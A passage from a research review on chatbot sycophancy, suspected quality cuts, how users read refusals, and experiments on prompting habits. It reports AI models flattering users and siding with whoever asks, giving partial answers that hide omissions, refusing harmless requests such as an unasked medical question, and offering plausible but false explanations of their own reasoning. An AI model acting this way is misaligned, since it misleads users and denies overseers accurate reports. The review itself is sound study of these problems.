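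The mirror theory describes individual conversations well, since the prompt included an instruction to match the user's tone. OpenAI also found that stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they generally did. But users' own messages cannot explain why so many people noticed a change in the same week. Decades of human writing cannot easily explain it either, although the model may have learned a tendency to agree from that writing, and later training may have strengthened it.

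The business theory is the hardest to judge because it combines several claims. There is good evidence that commercial metrics mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important metric by April 2025. In October, the head of ChatGPT linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

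There is less evidence that anyone wanted the extreme flattery of April. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update despite some harm to its reputation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a more direct claim about intent from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. He said ChatGPT's trainers had made it flatter people because users reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities. He was not speaking for OpenAI, and wanting to spare people's feelings is a different motive from wanting them to return every day.

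OpenAI's staff had warned about the model's flattery, so the company appears to have released it knowingly in one sense, but without intending that much flattery. It is unclear how much the figures on return visits influenced the decision, compared with users' stated preferences. The flattery that Reddit users described later in 2025 may also have had other causes, because many of them were using GPT-5.

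In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user dismissed the talk of improving the model's personality in the company's explanation: "That's not refinement. That's manipulation."

### Do companies secretly weaken their models?

Chatbot users also suspect that companies quietly make their models worse. In August 2025, a number of users reported that Claude's answers had deteriorated, and some accused Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirms the decline but attributes it to three bugs that intermittently affected replies in August and early September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often.

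The users were right that something had changed, and they noticed before Anthropic did. Its internal checks had missed the bugs, and at first the company could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On the accusation about money, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. While still announcing fixes, it had already denied degrading its models intentionally (Willison, 2025). Outsiders cannot inspect its servers, so they have to rely partly on its word, but the bugs are enough to explain the complaints.

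A later case gives more support to the suspicion of secret changes. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, a developer's blog post (ice-ice-bear, 2026), reports that Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its programming tool Claude Code to three changes in the product: an unannounced change to a default setting, a caching bug, and a line in the system prompt that lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. Someone at Anthropic had chosen the setting and written the line, even if nobody meant to make the tool worse.

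Sometimes users' standards may have changed rather than the model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines whether people judge a model more harshly after using better ones. The paper uses votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. Many of those models were fixed versions, so a fall in their ratings could not come from a secret change. The votes are therefore a better test of rising standards than forum complaints, which could come from either a worse product or a more demanding user. However, they cannot show that any particular complaint is mistaken, because companies do change models while keeping the name. The paper cites research that found differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's underlying model.

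Forum counts are ambiguous in the same way. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) reports that the share of Reddit posts describing a decline in performance rose by 9.3 percentage points after the release of GPT-5. Some of those users may have run into real faults, while others may have expected too much or missed GPT-4o's warmth. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that frustration with product updates grew from 2.4% to 7.8% of posts, even though the share calling something "dumb" or similar stayed at about 1%.

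## How users read refusals: experiments on declined requests

When a chatbot declines a request, the user can explain the refusal in at least five ways. They may think that the chatbot doesn't know the answer, that a rule forbids it to answer, that the company fears legal trouble, that they are being judged, or that someone is suppressing a point of view. A short refusal seldom shows which explanation is right.

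There is little evidence on how users themselves explain refusals. The most detailed comes from six people who used chatbots for mental health support. The large experiments asked people to rate refusals but not to say why they thought the chatbot had refused.

### What people think a refusal means

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking this support.

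The interviews are most informative about users feeling judged. One woman felt ashamed when a chatbot said it couldn't discuss something, and she said many people take such messages as blame. When another participant mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which he hadn't asked for. He began to worry about his privacy because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side.

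The wording of refusals may contribute to users feeling judged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the refusals. About 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the chatbot's own rules and 1% claimed inability. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals presented it as wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0–4%. The researchers studied only the models' replies and did not measure how many users felt judged.

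Some people blame a refusal on a rule. One of the six interviewees, whom a chatbot had refused to help in an online conflict, attributed the refusal to "safety protocols" but still felt "kind of betrayed".

The evidence for the other two suspicions consists of isolated remarks. One interviewee called blunt refusals "corporate" and saw them as a sign of carelessness, which is close to, but not the same as, suspecting that the company fears lawsuits. Tang and colleagues themselves point to legal pressure. A California law, for example, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. When the same interviewee asked about ritual uses of a prayer and was told "I can't break curses for you", she blamed "Western normative frameworks". The London student who thought Copilot was hiding its opinion of a public figure had a similar suspicion. *Longitudinal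 Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals as carrying moral judgements that developers program in or models learn, so such suspicions have some basis, although a refusal can reflect somebody's values without being an attempt to silence a viewpoint.

The best evidence that people take a refusal as a sign of ignorance comes from an experiment with 599 participants. They estimated the AI's confidence at about 30% when it refused to answer, about 46 percentage points lower than when it answered. The questions were about topics like swallowing chewing gum, so participants had little reason to suspect that the AI was forbidden to answer.

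### People preferred a false answer to a refusal

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react when a chatbot sometimes declines to answer. Adults in the United States each read 18 factual questions with replies the researchers had prepared using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. Half of the other replies were true and half were false.

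Some participants read only "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question." Others also read a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

On a five-point scale, participants gave true answers an average satisfaction rating of about 3.8, false answers 3.0 and unexplained refusals 1.2. They rated the true answers about 3.9 for accuracy and the false ones about 3.1, so they did not simply mistake the false answers for true ones. They were more satisfied with an answer they had some doubts about than with no answer.

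Among participants who read two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.2 to 1.9. Among those who read four, satisfaction rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group read each reason twice in the same words, which may have made it seem formulaic.

The refusals had no clear effect on trust. At the end, participants rated the AI on 13 items, including how trustworthy, believable and reliable it was, and the researchers averaged these into one score. The score was 0.09 points higher without refusals (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). This rules out a large average effect on the combined score, but the averaging could hide a change in trust alone.

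Refusals did not help people tell true answers from false ones either. The gap between their accuracy ratings was similar in all five groups, and participants did not find the remaining answers more believable when the AI had declined other questions. Half of the answers were false in every group, so the AI was no more accurate when it declined some questions, although a user might reasonably expect a chatbot that admits ignorance to be right more often when it does answer. The result therefore cannot show whether people would learn to trust a chatbot whose refusals prevented errors.

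By contrast, people who strongly preferred definite answers rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They also separated true from false answers less sharply than other participants, which left them somewhat more vulnerable to false ones.

Nahar and colleagues warn that preference training on such ratings could teach models to guess. People vote against refusals when they compare replies. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Arena, in which ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons and ordinary replies won 36%.

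### The same refusal under different motives

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with a harmless purpose resent a refusal more than people with a harmful one. Each of 480 participants in the United States asked eight questions, four with a harmless purpose and four with a harmful one. For example, a request for classic jokes was either for a light-hearted book or for material that might offend certain groups. The purpose appeared only in the participant's instructions, and GPT-4o had written the replies in advance.

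Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales. The table shows how far the average rating of each kind of refusal fell below that of a full answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 |
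| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 |

The researchers compared how much the kind of reply and the purpose mattered using eta squared, the share of the total variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. For ethical appropriateness, the kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation (eta squared = 0.219), and the purpose accounted for about 0.04% (eta squared = 0.0004).

The second figure understates the importance of purpose because it measures only the average effect. The coefficients in a fuller analysis imply that participants rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when their purpose was harmful, but a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate. Across all the replies, such differences nearly cancelled out. Zheng, Hu and colleagues write that people with a harmful purpose reacted more negatively to refusals, but this leaves out a separate term in their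 model for replies that did not suit the purpose. Once that term is included, a harmful purpose is associated with higher ratings of direct refusals for both appropriateness and satisfaction.

Participants also role-played their purposes, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in character. Someone who only pretends to need help may care less about the reason for a refusal than someone who really needs it.

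The most popular kind of refusal was what the researchers call partial compliance, in which the chatbot gave general information but left out specific details without saying so. Participants nevertheless found it about as transparent as a refusal that gave a reason. Partial compliance can therefore be a form of chatbot deception, because users may mistake the reply for the chatbot's best effort.

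### What users do after a refusal

Each explanation for a refusal makes a different next step seem sensible. The table shows the reasoning that links each explanation to a next step, but the studies here seldom recorded both what a user believed and what the user typed next.

| If the user thinks that | A natural next step is to | If the explanation is wrong, the user may |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't know | Look elsewhere | Give up on help that the chatbot could have given |
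| A rule forbids an answer | Drop the request or ask for something else | Blame a ban for a gap in knowledge |
| The company fears legal trouble | Dismiss the warning as boilerplate | Ignore sound advice |
| The chatbot is judging them | Explain their purpose or stop confiding | Lose a source of support |
| Someone is suppressing a viewpoint | Ask another chatbot | Trust an answer because the first chatbot withheld it |

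Kireyev used conversation logs to study whether users continue after a refusal. A model may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one another time. If chance decides which user gets the refusal, comparing the two groups shows its effect. Kireyev made 13 such comparisons, using older models and requests that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of these Kireyev found that some users kept retrying the refused request.

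The method works only if there are no hidden differences between the refused and answered requests. It also cannot show why people stopped sending messages. They may have given up, opened a new conversation or gone to another chatbot, or they may have got a good answer and had nothing more to ask.

When people try again, they usually say what was wrong with the reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified messages in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 26.5% were retries with feedback, and 4.8% were retries without it. These figures cover all unsatisfactory replies, so the proportions after a refusal may differ.

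Adding context can help or backfire. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated conversations with harmless users, explaining a genuine purpose brought more help than objecting to a refusal or just rewording the request. But in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), four small open-weight models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt began with a claim of professional authority. A user who adds context and is refused again may conclude that the chatbot distrusts them personally, when the added words may just have made the request resemble a forbidden one.

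In the mental health interviews, one man became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject and told him to seek help, but later decided it had done the right thing. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. The interviewee who had asked about prayer switched to Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though in less depth than she wanted. Another participant came to see the refusal as "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help.

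### Should a chatbot give its reasons?

Both experiments support giving a reason, at least when refusals are rare. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* rated an explained refusal about 0.8 points higher than a direct one for satisfaction and about 1.5 points higher for transparency. An accurate reason also helps the user decide whether to clarify the request, look elsewhere or stop asking.

A false reason for a refusal can be just as satisfying as a true one. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the researchers assigned the reasons, which did not describe anything the AI had found, and other participants received correct answers to the same questions. The rise in satisfaction shows that people liked having a reason, but it does not show that the reason helped them understand the refusal.

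The explanation for a refusal that most comforts users may also be inaccurate. One of the women Tang and colleagues interviewed liked that the companion app Replika declined a subject by saying it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". This wording blames the software and spares the user shame. But if a fixed rule blocks the subject, the user may try again later, hoping the chatbot has learned. An ethical explanation may describe the rule correctly but imply that a user who meant no harm did something wrong.

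The model may have made up the reason it gives for a refusal, as with any account a chatbot gives of itself. A provider can give a more reliable explanation when a separate filter has blocked a message, because the software can record which rule the filter applied and show it to the user. When the model itself declines, it is safer to say plainly what it will not do than to invent a cause. The woman who liked Replika's wording also preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because at least "you know when it's happening".

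## Whether the prompting habits work: controlled tests

ChatGPT users have become less polite and now leave more for the chatbot to work out. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, taken from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Polite or sociable wording, such as "please", appeared in 16.2% of requests in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. Among requests for a task, the share that named the action, such as "translate", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. More people typed a fragment such as "to English" or pasted a text with no instruction. Follow-up messages like "continue" account for part of the drop, but among opening messages alone the share still fell from 67.6% to 55.4%.

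Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to expect the system to infer what they want. The prompts are consistent with this, but ChatGPT also had many more users by 2025, and the newcomers may have written tersely from the start. Many of the London students favoured detailed prompts, but a terse one can be enough when the task is obvious, such as translating a pasted Spanish letter.

Researchers cannot tell from prompt records whether a habit improves the answers, so they give a model the same task in different wordings and compare the results.

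### Politeness and rudeness

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, asking each one ten times in each of five tones. The model got 80.8% right when the question began with a phrase such as "Would you be so kind", and 84.8% when it began with an insult such as "You poor creature". That gap amounts to two more correct answers out of 50. Because the ten runs used the same questions, they show that the gap was stable for those 50 but provide little evidence about whether rudeness helps on others.

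The same researchers repeated the test in February 2026, and the gap nearly vanished. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) reports these results alongside a larger experiment, which used 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and added threats and extravagant praise of the chatbot.

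| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Extravagant praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 60.5% |

No tone was best for every model. Ordinary courtesy made little difference, while the extreme tones hurt performance most in the two smallest models. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between quicker and more careful ways of reasoning, but they call this speculative.

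*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Rude prompts usually did slightly worse than neutral or polite ones. In philosophy, for example, they lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama by about three percentage points compared with neutral prompts. But only four of the 54 comparisons by subject were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

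Results for longer answers are mixed too. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) found that polite prompts raised the average quality of replies by up to 11%, but not consistently across three languages and several models. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, with no way to know in advance which. A better answer after adding "please" to one question is therefore weak evidence that it will help on the next.

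### Tips and threats

Some people promise a chatbot money, on the theory that it could try harder if it wanted to. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model did eight kinds of puzzle, such as sums, Sudoku and reading distorted text, 20 times under each set of instructions. The models got 68.6% right when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, 68.1% when it ruled out payment, and 68.5% when it didn't mention money.

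Belotti and colleagues found that promising a tip had no detectable effect on accuracy in these puzzles. They did not test whether a tip makes an essay longer or more detailed. Their explanation, that a model has no effort to adjust because the prompt does not alter its underlying computation, goes further than their results. Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and a prompt can change how much they write.

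In the table above, GPT-5-nano scored 11 percentage points lower with a threat than with a neutral prompt. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with a threat, by 1.3 points. Someone who had tried threats only on Gemini 2.5 Flash might conclude that chatbots work better when threatened.

### Expert roles

The student who told ChatGPT to assume it was an expert before reading a paper was using a well-known prompting trick. The usual theory is that the role gives the chatbot access to better knowledge. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert roles on six mostly small, open-weight models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a brief expert role lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. Roles improved tone and format, for instance by adding a subject line and a list of specific questions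 to a professional email.

Newer and larger models also respond unevenly. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests in which real users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, and ran each on eight models with and without the role. They added instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. Another language model rated the replies for expert depth from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed well with those of three people who scored a sample.

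Assigning a role clearly increased the depth of replies in six of the eight models, by about one point in four Qwen models and 0.4 points in GPT-5.4. But the share of replies that followed all the checkable instructions fell in every model, by 17 to 30 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 78% to 58%.

One user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role in the prompt, the model described a generic procedure. With "as a data scientist" added, the reply also included a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The model already had this medical knowledge and did not get it from the role, since data scientists are not doctors. The role seems to have changed what counted as a suitable answer.

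When prompts assigned the model a role, its replies often contained more unsupported statistics, names and citations, mainly because they were longer. A user who takes technical detail as a sign of expertise could therefore trust an answer more when it needs more checking.

### Whose side a chatbot takes

People who complain about flattery often suspect that a chatbot would have agreed with anyone. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum had sided with the person who posted. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and 11 models judged both versions. On average, the models told both people they were not in the wrong for 48% of the conflicts.

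| Model | Conflicts in which it cleared both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |

The tests ran from March to September 2025, so they cover older models. The 48% may overstate the problem a little, because the models had to choose between "wrong" and "not wrong", and in some quarrels neither person behaves badly. GPT-4o may also have made the other person more sympathetic when it rewrote the story. But these problems affected every model, so they cannot easily explain why some models cleared both sides four times as often as others.

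### Telling a chatbot not to flatter

Cheng and colleagues also tried instructing the models to be less validating, less indirect and so on. When the instruction left out the words "when it is appropriate", the models stopped being supportive even where support was reasonable. Including those words gave erratic results. On posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, GPT-4o had been evasive 87 percentage points more often than human commenters. The instruction cut this gap to 6 points, but the gap in emotional validation grew from 76 to 92 points.

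Asking for two opposite perspectives worked better for one problem, the model's tendency to accept the user's description of events without question. On the same posts, GPT-4o did this 34 points more often than people without the request and 16 points more often with it. Of these tests, this one is closest to the Reddit habit of assigning ChatGPT the role of a critic. Asking for both sides has an advantage over asking only for criticism because it does not presume that the user's idea is bad. Cheng and colleagues point out that people may not want two opposing views on a sensitive subject.

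One Reddit user thought ChatGPT, like a toddler, heard only the forbidden word in "don't do X", and so preferred positive instructions. Testing this would require giving the same request in both forms, such as "don't open with praise" and "open with your main criticism". Anti-flattery prompts in experiments usually mix the two. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), for example, uses the prompt "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". If such a prompt works, the result doesn't show which half was responsible. The toddler theory therefore remains unproven, but the user's advice may still be good, because "open with your main criticism" describes the wanted reply, while a model told "don't open with praise" can still praise in the next sentence.

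### Changing the question

Reddit users who noticed that answers leaned towards their own wording were right. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy increases as users move from asking a question to making a statement to expressing a conviction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites research in which turning a user's claim into a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

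Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models the same situations in eight wordings. Asking for reassurance or expressing distress often made the models more agreeable. Raising a doubt about one's own view or asking for an independent judgement tended to make them less so. They measured sensitivity as the share of pairs of wordings in which the model flatters the user in one wording but not the other. Eight wordings make 28 pairs. If a model flatters the user in only two wordings, 2 × 6 = 12 pairs differ, and the score is 12/28, or about 0.43. A model that flatters the user in every wording scores 0, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are honest.

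Some people describe their own conflicts as if they had happened to strangers, because they believe a chatbot sides with whoever is typing. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, this changed the tone more than the verdict. GPT-4o's excess validation of people in the wrong fell from 76 to 32 points. But GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of conflicts, down from 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 68%, up from 67%. A story told in the third person can still favour one side, because the writer chooses what to include.

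### One quarrel in three versions

A user can run a small version of these tests. In this invented example, Maya lent her brother Tom £300. He bought concert tickets before paying her back, and she cancelled the birthday dinner she had promised him.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Leading | My brother owes me £300 and bought concert tickets instead of paying me back. I cancelled the birthday dinner I'd promised him. Please tell me I'm not the bad one here. |
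| Neutral | Maya lent her brother Tom £300. He bought concert tickets before repaying her, and she cancelled the birthday dinner she had promised him. How reasonable was each of them, and what else would you need to know? |
| Other side | I owe my sister £300 and bought concert tickets before paying her back. She cancelled the birthday dinner she'd promised me. Please tell me I'm not the bad one here. |

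Comparing the leading and neutral versions shows whether Maya's wording affects the judgement. If the chatbot clears her only in response to the leading version, she should give that reassurance little weight. But the neutral version drops both the plea and the first person, so a difference in the answers could come from either change. To separate them, Maya could keep "my brother" and "I" but ask, "How reasonable was each of us?" *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) uses similar pairs, in which one prompt is a plea for reassurance and the other is a question about what evidence would support each possible explanation.

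Comparing Maya's version with Tom's tests whether the chatbot favours the person asking. If it tells each of them that the other behaved badly, it has contradicted itself. If it tells both that they did nothing terrible, it may be flattering them, or it may judge that neither did much wrong. The neutral version helps distinguish these two explanations because the reply covers both people.

One reply to each version is not enough, because replies vary by chance. Suppose Maya tries the leading and neutral versions five times each, and the chatbot backs her five times with the leading version and once with the neutral one. If the wording made no difference, the chance that at least five of those six favourable replies would come from the leading version is about 2%. If the result were five and three instead, the chance of a split at least that favourable to the leading version would be about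 22%, so it would be weak evidence that the wording matters. These comparisons can only help her judge how far to trust the chatbot's opinion on cancelling the dinner, not whether she was right to cancel it.

### Starting a new conversation

Maya should run each version in a new conversation, or the chatbot may carry over what she wrote before. Some users also start new conversations because they think a chatbot gradually starts to agree with them. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a test of this in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Researchers from MIT and Penn State then compared five models' replies with and without this history. The history made four of the five models more agreeable when they gave personal advice.

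The largest increase came when the model had a stored profile, a short summary of what it had learned about the user. Opening a new conversation does not remove this profile, so a user who wants a fresh start also has to turn memory off or use a temporary chat, if the product offers one.

The common theory is only partly right about the cause. Unrelated text from artificial conversations, which contained nothing about the user, also made some models more agreeable, so length alone may have an effect. Political mirroring, however, increased only when the model could infer the user's views, which it did correctly about half the time, according to the users.

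A chatbot that knows a user's circumstances may have better grounds for agreeing, so more agreement is not always worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels each user claim as valid or not, so that graders can separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. The participants in the MIT study kept everything in one long conversation, so starting new conversations may help less for people who already do it often.

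### Asking the chatbot why

Two studies from Anthropic suggest that a chatbot asked why it behaved oddly can give a plausible but wrong answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning to do it.

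In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that models write before they answer mentions what influenced the answer. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models may do better. A chatbot that flatters Maya by agreeing with her can likewise list facts from her story as its reasons and leave out the effect of her plea.

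In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked Grok why, it gave several conflicting reasons. One, which news outlets reported, was that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension an error and said Grok did not know the reason for it. His statement is not proof, but Grok's contradictory replies could not establish the reason either.

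A chatbot's explanation can still suggest something to test. If the chatbot tells Maya that it agreed because she sounded upset, she can take the distress out of the prompt and see whether the verdict changes, which gives her evidence that the explanation alone can't.

### How the habits compare with the companies' advice

The tests support some habits and the theories behind them, but other habits help for a different reason or not at all.

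| Habit | Theory behind it | What the tests suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question | The answer leans towards the wording | Works for the reason users give |
| Start a new conversation | The chatbot comes round to the user's views | Probably helps, partly because the conversation is shorter; a stored profile can undo it |
| Assign an expert role | The role unlocks better knowledge | Often adds depth by changing the kind of answer, but can reduce accuracy and obedience to other instructions |
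| Describe oneself as a stranger | The chatbot sides with whoever is typing | Softens the validation but hardly changes the verdict |
| Forbid flattery | The chatbot is holding back a frank opinion | Changes the manner, with erratic results |
| Promise a tip | The chatbot can try harder | No effect on accuracy |
| Insult or threaten it | Pressure makes it concentrate | Small or harmful effects in most models |
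| Ask it why it did something | The chatbot can observe its own workings | Produces an explanation that may be false |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice to developers matches only part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) advises starting without bribes or tips because they are generally unnecessary, which fits the results of Belotti and colleagues. Both companies recommend telling a model what to do rather than what to avoid. This is consistent with the Reddit user's practice but doesn't necessarily support the toddler theory.

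The advice on roles is harder to reconcile with the tests. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic recommended giving Claude a role and suggested that this could make it more accurate in complex work such as legal analysis. When Ji and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a role, its answers gained no depth, and its score for complete, usable work fell from 4.05 to 3.82 out of 5. Anthropic was advising developers who write a detailed system prompt for a single purpose, while Ji and colleagues tested short roles from ordinary users' messages, so people who assign a role in a chat window may not get the benefit Anthropic described.

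## Whether noticing flattery changes trust and judgement

Some ChatGPT users think flattery can't mislead them because they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who mentally filter out the compliments and keep the rest of the reply. This works only if they notice the flattery and if noticing it stops it from affecting their judgement. Half of the participants in the scenario interviews by Shi and colleagues missed the flattery. Other researchers have tested both assumptions in experiments, mostly with people who talked to a chatbot themselves.

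### Spotting compliments and spotting agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot first mentioned benefits and drawbacks, then asked for the participant's opinion. With some participants it then took their side, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while with the others it kept presenting both sides. Within each group, the chatbot complimented some participants, with remarks such as "That's an excellent point!", and kept a neutral, professional tone with the rest.

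Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how authentic the chatbot seemed. One question was whether it was pretending in order to please its users.

| Tone | Chatbot kept to both sides | Chatbot switched to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Switching sides made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. This reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, and judging by the standard errors, neither difference would probably be significant on its own. The effect on trust is even less certain. Sun and Wang inferred it from a mediation analysis, which relies on a correlation between finding the chatbot authentic and trusting it. But some people may have found it authentic because they already trusted it.

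In written comments, 26 people whose chatbot had both praised and agreed with them were sceptical of it, which is about half of that group if the four groups were of similar size. One compared it to a human "yes man". By contrast, a man whose neutral chatbot had taken his side did not think it was programmed to agree. "I think I was making good points", he wrote. He was wrong, because the chatbot had instructions to support whatever view he expressed.

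In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun concludes that people often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect when a chatbot shifts its opinion in a neutral tone. The ratings partly support this. When asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, people gave the chatbot that switched sides an average of 4.58 out of 7 and the one that didn't 4.01, a small difference for a complete change of position. Neither compliments nor agreement had much effect on people's average opinion of self-driving cars, which was about the same before and after the conversation.

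People are much better at recognising agreement when a questionnaire draws their attention to it, which doesn't happen when they are using a chatbot for help with a task. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots that were either very sycophantic or only slightly so. The ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large effect. The difference was about as large for uncritical agreement (d = 2.17) as for fawning (d = 1.85).

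In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One program was supposed to identify people with high incomes, but its data had ten low earners for every high earner, so it could be right most of the time while missing nearly all the high earners. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. The researchers kept the chatbots similar in other ways, including how positive they sounded.

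With the agreeing chatbot, the students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed unhelpful advice more often and did significantly worse. Yet 71% of them noticed no difference between the chatbots. Novices are the least able to notice, because they don't know which of their ideas are wrong. An ordinary chatbot might also correct them less reliably than the better chatbot did, because the researchers gave a second model the solutions and had it pass each student's mistakes to the better chatbot.

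### Taking the user's side in a conflict

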